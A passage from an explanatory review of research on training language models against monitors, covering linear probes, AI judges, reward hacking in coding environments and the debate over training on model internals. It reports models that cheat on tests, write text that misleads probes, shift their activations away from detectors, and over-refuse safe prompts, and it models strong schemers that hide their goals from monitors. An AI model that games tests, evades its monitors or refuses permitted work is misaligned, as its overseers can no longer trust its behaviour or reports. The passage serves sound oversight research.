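Fel and colleagues got even lower harmfulness without refitting. They froze a copy of the original model, ran each response through it, and computed the reward from a fixed direction in the copy's activations. Because the score came from the copy, the model in training could lower it only by changing the text, not by shifting its own activations. Average harmfulness fell to 0.01 on both models, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for updated probes with gradients. The original probe kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85.

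Models trained with this method refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts, compared with 2% to 10% after training through the probe. When training ran longer, their answers turned into long moral lectures or repeated refusals. A fixed monitor on a frozen copy can therefore keep working as a detector even when training leads the model to produce useless text that the monitor scores as safe.

The updated probes also had side effects. At the selected checkpoints, no more than 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Some models reinterpreted the request as something harmless, such as a cooking question, or appeared to comply but gave no usable instructions. A large share of the responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text, such as endless repetition or almost empty answers. Broken text counts as harmless, so part of the fall in harmfulness came from the models no longer answering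 coherently. The honesty experiments did not have this problem.

A probe penalty discourages one property but does not describe a good answer. Adding more probes for the same property, or changing their schedule, does not fix this. A developer could add examples of good refusals to the main loss, and should track the share of broken responses alongside the harmfulness score.

### Monitors in reinforcement learning

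Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) report in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that detector penalties can also produce honest models without any of these refitting schemes. They trained models in a coding environment where cheating on the tests arose naturally, and penalized them using a deception probe. Some models became honest. Others kept cheating, either with activations that no longer triggered the probe or with text that misled it.

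Training produced honest models when the detector penalty and KL regularization were both high enough. KL regularization penalizes a model for giving its responses very different probabilities from those its starting version gives. A plausible reason for needing both is that the detector penalty removes the incentive for cheating that gets detected, while KL regularization discourages the model from changing enough to find a way to cheat undetected.

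Taufeeque and colleagues also found that activations drifted away from the probe during reinforcement learning whether or not there was a penalty. They argue that a penalty without gradients encourages only misleading text, because it rewards the model's choice of text and not its activations. Drift alone could make even a monitor that had no part in training less accurate. The low AUCs after DPO with a text classifier would be consistent with that.

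Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) partly disagree in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their experiments, a penalty without gradients was enough to shift the activations away from a probe. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole in the tests, using ten random seeds per setting. Simple penalties based on a probe or an AI judge failed to stop the cheating in most runs.

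Accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well a monitor worked during training. Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with simulated ones that made random mistakes. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. Random mistakes leave the model no pattern to exploit. In this environment, code that ran earned 0.5 and passing the tests earned another 3. With a penalty of 3 and a 90% accurate monitor, the expected rewards were

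```
cheating:         3.5 − 0.9 · 3                =  0.80
honest attempt:   0.5 + 0.35 · 3 − 0.1 · 3     =  1.25
```

Here 0.35 is the model's chance of solving a problem honestly, and 0.1 is the monitor's chance of flagging an honest attempt. Honesty has a higher expected reward than cheating as long as the monitor's mistakes are random. If the model finds a kind of cheating that the monitor always misses, the expected reward for cheating rises to 3.5.

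Using several monitors helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If one of ten equally weighted monitors misses a trick and the other nine detect it, the response receives 90% of the full penalty on average, whether the developer averages the monitors or picks one at random. If all ten miss it, the response receives no penalty under either method.

Wong and colleagues found that AI judges share many weaknesses. In runs trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges from other developers, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34%. These estimates are rough because they come from only three runs, with 95% intervals from about 12% to 51%. The held-out judges lost about three-quarters as much accuracy as the training judge. In the probe calculation, that ratio would require a cosine of about 0.75 with one training probe. The comparison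 is loose, but it suggests that a judge from another company is not automatically an independent check. All the judges used the same prompt, and stronger or better-prompted judges might share fewer weaknesses.

Stronger penalties reduced cheating but were associated with more drift away from the probe. When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and set to its highest strength, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Screening drops flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. It prevented the drift in the probe runs, although some models still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start. Screening had no benefit with AI judges.

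Here too, good behaviour during training did not guarantee a reliable monitor. Probes fitted to examples of cheating from earlier runs suppressed cheating in new runs, but the activations still drifted away from the probes. The low cheating rate alone would not have revealed this drift.

### Whether to train on monitors at all

Some researchers think developers should keep monitors of a model's internals out of training entirely, and call training on them "the most forbidden technique". Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that using internals in training at least deserves research. Some goals are hard to specify through outputs alone, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching, and the model's internals might make this easier.

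Nanda also argues that critics hold this method to an unusually strict standard, because all training puts pressure on an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Experiments are needed to determine whether internals are a worse target than outputs. Developers also might not lose much by training on internals, since Nanda thinks no lie detector is reliable enough to trust yet.

The main objection is that developers need to keep some monitors out of training as a test set. Developers who train only on a model's outputs can still examine its written reasoning and activations for signs that the good behaviour is superficial. If they also train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have no independent way to find out why. One commenter on Nanda's post adds that companies tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has proved that it breaks their monitors, and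 argues that they should first have to show that it doesn't.

Nanda replies that a model's internals can be tested in many ways, and that training against one test need not ruin the others. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts may still work. Fel and colleagues use a five-level scale: reuse the original probe, refit a linear probe, fit a nonlinear one, read another layer, or use a different model. In their language-model experiments, refitting a linear probe was usually enough. Reading another layer was less useful if the developer reused old probes, because the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, even though the harmfulness penalty applied to layer 19.

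Nanda is more worried about probes that a developer refits regularly than about frozen ones. Training against a frozen probe puts pressure on only one direction, so if the model moves the concept elsewhere, a new probe can probably still find it. With repeated refitting, training puts pressure on each new direction the concept moves to, and could eventually favour models that no probe can read.

Fel and colleagues produced this effect in a very small network by repeatedly removing every linear trace of an unwanted feature from one layer. When they did this at least every ten steps, the network kept using the feature in a nonlinear form. A linear probe could explain at most 1.4% of the feature's variation, while a nonlinear probe could explain 99%. When they waited 20 steps or more between removals, the feature came back in linear form.

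A similar effect appeared in DINOv2, a much larger image model trained to classify birds. A technique called LEACE removed the linear traces of each picture's background from one layer. At that layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUC of only 0.59 for the background, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

The language models in the harmfulness experiments did not show this pattern. Even with a refit after every update, new linear probes reached an AUC of at least 0.84. But those runs lasted only 50 updates. In the small network, the nonlinear form developed more slowly than the linear one, so these runs could have been too short for it to appear.

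### When training is worth the risk

*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, expresses the dispute as a formula. A scheming model hides its real goals from its developers. Before training, a model may be aligned (probability A), a weak schemer that the monitor can detect (probability W), or a strong schemer that the monitor cannot detect (probability S).

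Suppose training removes all the weak schemers. If it has no other effect, aligned models and strong schemers both become more likely, in the same proportion as before. The post defines R as the factor by which training raises the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The chance of a strong schemer does not increase as long as

```
R ≥ 1 + W/A
```

With A = 0.3, W = 0.6 and S = 0.1, R must be at least 3. At R = 1, the chance of a strong schemer would rise from 10% to 25%, although the chance of an aligned model would also rise, from 30% to 75%. The formula implies that developers should be more careful when a monitor finds problems in many versions of a model, because W is then high.

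Nobody knows R in practice. The post suggests estimating it by building several monitors with uncorrelated errors, training against some and testing with the rest. One commenter doubts that developers could find enough such monitors today, and recommends keeping monitors as far from training as possible.

The probe calculation gives an idea of how demanding this is. If a held-out probe has cosine a with each of K training probes, and the training probes have cosine c with one another, its score moves

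```
K · a / ( 1 + (K − 1) · c )
```

times as much as theirs. For a held-out probe to be as independent of ten training probes as it would be of one at a cosine of 0.25, a must be about 0.08. The least similar pair of toxicity probes had a cosine of about 0.17. Fitting another probe to a new sample of the same data would therefore not be enough. The developer would need a monitor built in a different way, and would have to check that it still detects the right behaviour, since a probe that detects nothing useful can also have a low cosine.

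The doubt about uncorrelated monitors is strongest for scheming, where a missed case could be disastrous. Another comment on the post defends training on flagged examples when failures are frequent but individually not very harmful, such as deliberately poor work. Developers then gain little from watching the same failure recur, and removing it could make the model more useful for safety research.
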